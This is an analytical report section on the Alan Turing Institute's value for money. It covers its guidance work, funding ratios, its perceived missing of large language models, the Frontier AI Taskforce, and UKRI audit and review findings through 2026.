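One of the Institute's best-known products is its guidance on explaining decisions made with AI, published with the Information Commissioner's Office in 2020. The Institute told the panel that this was the most cited guidance of its kind in the world and had informed a Google tool for examining the fairness of algorithms. Jean Innes, the incoming chief executive, called it only "a useful contribution to the debate" in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). A good university department could have written it. Hall and Pesenti had given the job to the Institute by name, so the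 Institute's authorship is weak evidence that nobody else could have done it.

A single university could also have written the 2019 guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector, which the panel called a "significant achievement" and the first internationally recognised guidance on AI for policy makers. But a single university would probably have found it harder to get a dozen government departments to use it.

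The case for additionality is stronger for the health data lab that the Institute set up with the Royal Statistical Society during the pandemic. The lab brought together experts from across the country to develop statistical and machine learning methods for the government's questions about Covid-19. The panel also singled out the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which opened in 2022 and brings policy makers together with researchers from many disciplines. A university can take part in such work, but it is less well placed to recruit and coordinate its rivals.

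Data Study Groups are short research sprints in which PhD students work on real problems from companies, charities and public bodies. By the time of the review, the Institute had held 20, covering over 80 problems with more than 1,000 participants, or about four problems and 50 people each time. A large university could run a similar event, though it might not draw students from as many places. These numbers don't show how many organisations got an answer they could use.

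The Institute's air traffic project with NATS, Project Bluebird, is harder to judge. The panel described it as "delivering" the world's first AI system able to control a section of airspace in live trials, which could mean a result or an aim. NATS put its own resources into the Institute, which suggests it valued the partnership. But engineering departments also work with large companies, and the panel did not explain why this project needed a national institute.

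The Institute's technical staff may be its best claim to have provided something that would not otherwise have existed. Software engineers and data scientists in its Research Engineering Group worked on projects across the Institute, and a second team developed tools and good practice. The review describes both as resources "that no university and few commercial firms could match". The Turing Way, an online handbook for reproducible and ethical data science with over 400 contributors, falls within the second team's field. University research grants often pay for engineers only as long as a project lasts, so a permanent central team could plausibly do things a department could not.

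Some of the Institute's work for government would also not have happened otherwise. GCHQ, MI5 and the Ministry of Defence all worked with it, and departments paid for its contracts from their own budgets, which is better evidence of usefulness than a count of reports. The panel thought that placing Institute staff inside departments was very valuable. But the Institute had no single process for checking the quality of advice and software issued under the Turing name, and the panel asked it to create one.

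### How much other money did core funding attract?

The panel wanted the Institute to keep attracting money from other sources, but did not say how much it had raised so far for each pound of core funding. A rough estimate from the 2022-23 accounts is £2.50 for every £1, counting that year's £5 million leadership award as core funding. About £1.50 of this came from other government grants and contracts, and only about £1 from outside government.

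The £1.50 may have paid for useful work, but the research councils and departments could have spent it at universities instead. The £1 from companies, charities and universities was not necessarily a gain either, since some of them might have paid for similar research elsewhere. But the "one-stop shop" that companies and overseas partners had praised may well have attracted some projects that would not otherwise have happened.

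### Did the Institute miss large language models?

The harshest criticism came in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and made large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text) famous. Martin Goodson, then of the Royal Statistical Society, which was the Institute's partner in the Covid-19 lab, called the Institute "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK" (quoted in *How not to build an AI Institute*, 2025).

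On 13 June 2023 the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague published a report on British AI policy, in which they wrote that the Institute had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge", Times Higher Education reported. They wanted the government to wind down the Institute's functions and fund a new national laboratory, Sentinel, to test advanced AI and learn how to control it. Goodson, Blair and Hague all wrote in the year the government abolished BEIS, but they were mostly judging what the Institute had done before then.

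The Institute's director, Adrian Smith, called the report's comments "ill-informed" and said it had been written without wide consultation. He defended the Institute as a body that applied AI to national challenges and brought experts together, but did not argue in these comments that it had kept Britain at the cutting edge. He also asked for significant investment in AI research.

Ministers had never been very clear about the Institute's job. They had called it the champion of AI research, but nobody had asked it to build models that could compete with big technology companies' models, and it could not have afforded to. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the British company Stability AI, told the Lords committee that GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in March 2023, had cost about $100 million to train and develop. Blair and Hague put the budget of DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory,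 at about £1 billion a year before a recent merger.

| Item | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| EPSRC's core fund for the Institute, 2022-23 | £10 million |
| The Institute's total income, 2022-23 | £52 million |
| Training and development of GPT-4 | $100 million |
| DeepMind's budget for one year | £1 billion |

The Institute's total income was about a twentieth of DeepMind's budget, and most of it was tied to particular projects. British universities were also far behind DeepMind, which produced the vast majority of the top AI papers by UK-based researchers in 2020, according to an analysis cited by Blair and Hague. They also argued that funding nothing was better than funding something too small to matter globally. This criticism applies as much to the government that set the budget as to the Institute.

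Researchers can do useful work on language models without training the largest ones. Brooks told the Lords that his company had adapted an open model from Meta within days, and that people had downloaded the result about 300,000 times in a month. His examples date from the summer of 2023, when more powerful open models were available than in the BEIS years. Still, studying what existing models could do and warning ministers about them would have cost far less than building one.

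The critics had a better case on this point. In 2017, the year the Institute took on AI, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A 2023 Tony Blair Institute report, presumably the same one, said that the government's advisory channels had not picked up transformers or their use in language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines, and that even the latest strategies of the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Cambridge and the government made "little to no mention" of such models.

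The Institute published its Turing 2.0 strategy in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. In the introduction, it listed the ethics guidance, the new discipline of data-centric engineering and its help in the pandemic among its achievements, and described its founding aim as being the national institute for data science "(and later AI)" (Alan Turing Institute, 2023). Innes later told the Lords that language models had been "current in the research community for some time". If so, a national institute with hundreds of researchers in its network had a chance to anticipate them and tell ministers. The government had its own AI Council and Office for AI, so the Institute was not the only body to miss that chance.

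### Why did ministers build a separate taskforce?

The government announced an initial £100 million for an expert taskforce on 24 April 2023, according to the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. The sum was almost twice the Alan Turing Institute's total income for the previous year. Ministers first called the new body the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large general-purpose models it would study, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September.

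Two years earlier, the Institute had seemed a natural base for a bigger national effort. In *Transforming Our World With AI* (2021), UKRI wanted a central organisation, "building on the successes of The Alan Turing Institute", to bring British AI researchers together. Smith was still arguing in June 2023 that the government needed a trusted adviser on AI and that the Institute was "uniquely placed" to be one.

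The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, appeared with Innes before the Lords committee on 12 September 2023. Hogarth said the main aim was "state capacity", meaning that the government should have its own experts to test AI models, so that companies were not "marking their own homework". He reported to the prime minister and the DSIT secretary. When he arrived at DSIT, he found one researcher with a background in machine learning, who was working as the secretary of state's special adviser. Eleven weeks later he had a team with 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI. The taskforce's advisory board included the head of GCHQ and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

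An independent charity could not easily have done this job. Ministers could not give the Institute orders, its trustees could veto decisions, and some departments had found it too slow. The taskforce also planned to combine AI research with the government's knowledge of cyber and biological attacks, though secrecy alone did not rule the Institute out, since it had worked with the security services. The decision therefore does not prove that the Institute had failed at research. But Hogarth's account of DSIT suggests that the Institute's advice and secondments had not given the new department much expertise of its own, and when ministers wanted that expertise quickly, they chose not to build on the Institute.

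Innes welcomed the committee's inquiry and urged people to work together quickly. As examples of what the Institute could offer, she described the guidance on explaining AI decisions and a study of online abuse, in which 12 Premier League footballers had received half of the abusive tweets. Both were relevant to the risks of AI, but neither was research on large language models.

### Could anyone trace the money?

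Because the panel struggled to work out how the Institute had used its core funding, it could not easily see where the main benefits had come from. UKRI's funding auditors, who checked the Institute's use of research grants, gave it "limited assurance", a worse rating than the "moderate assurance" it received for governance. They had three concerns:

- Staff did not fill in timesheets consistently on UKRI projects. If someone divided their time between projects, the auditors could not be confident that the salary costs charged to each one matched the hours worked.
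- The Institute had no method for working out how much of its building and central costs to charge to research grants. It used a flat rate, which EPSRC had agreed to as an interim solution.
- The Institute recorded core spending when it paid the bills rather than when it incurred the costs. Companies normally do the latter, but EPSRC had previously issued guidance that led the Institute to do the former.

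EPSRC therefore shared the blame for the second and third problems. The timesheets were the Institute's own failing. Until the Institute fixed the problems, UKRI was going to check its final spending statements more closely before making the last payment on a grant.

None of this shows that the Institute wasted the money. Someone with a missing timesheet may still have done the work, and a flat rate can be too low as well as too high. Core funding is hard to match to results because it pays for overheads that many projects share. The Institute received a clean audit opinion on its 2022-23 accounts, and UKRI's governance auditors thought its process for managing large grants appeared to follow good practice.

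A clean audit opinion mainly means that the accounts give a fair picture of the charity's finances. It doesn't show that money spent on the Institute achieved more than the same money would have at a university. After eight years of public funding, the Institute and EPSRC lacked the records they needed to make that case.

### What did later reviewers decide?

The panel still recommended another five years of core funding, on conditions that included a financial plan and spending that EPSRC could track. It recommended at least £15 million a year, roughly what the Institute had been receiving. The panel warned that with too little funding, the Institute might be unable to attract other money or act on its priorities, which would make it poor value. Blair and Hague had also thought that scale mattered, but had concluded that the Institute should not be kept.

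In 2024, UKRI awarded the Institute £100 million, or £20 million a year, a third more than the panel's minimum. EPSRC's Kedar Pandya said at the time that the long-term funding would let the Institute carry out Turing 2.0, according to UKRI.

The criticism continued in July 2025, when the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, called for a new board of trustees, and one of its authors said that the Institute had "failed to deliver" (UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank* (2025)). That September the science minister, Lord Vallance, told Parliament that the Institute had made progress with its reforms but still had to move away from a broad portfolio of projects. By then critics were also judging the two years after BEIS closed, so their complaints are weaker evidence about the BEIS years than those made in 2023.

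At the start of April 2026, UKRI published the findings of an independent midterm review. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the reviewers found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". UKTN's headline, *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026), went further than the reviewers by applying that verdict to the whole Institute.

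The reviewers wanted the Institute to have a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. They also told it to restore the outside scientific advice it had lost when its advisory board lapsed, and to agree a value-for-money framework with EPSRC. The last recommendation is striking because EPSRC's panel had already asked for clear financial plans and performance measures in 2023, and UKRI had since committed £100 million.

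UKRI asked the institute for a plan by September 2026 and promised to have it independently assessed. New leaders would be responsible for the plan. Doug Gurr had just left the institute to chair the Competition and Markets Authority, and a new chief executive, George Williamson, was due to start in May, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*.

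On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress" towards better value for the taxpayer. The timing fits the assessment UKRI had promised, but the newspaper called it a "midterm review", the name UKRI had used in April, so it is not certain that this was the promised assessment. "Positive progress" is a milder verdict than "satisfactory", and it concerns the Institute's recent reforms rather than how it spent public money in the BEIS years.
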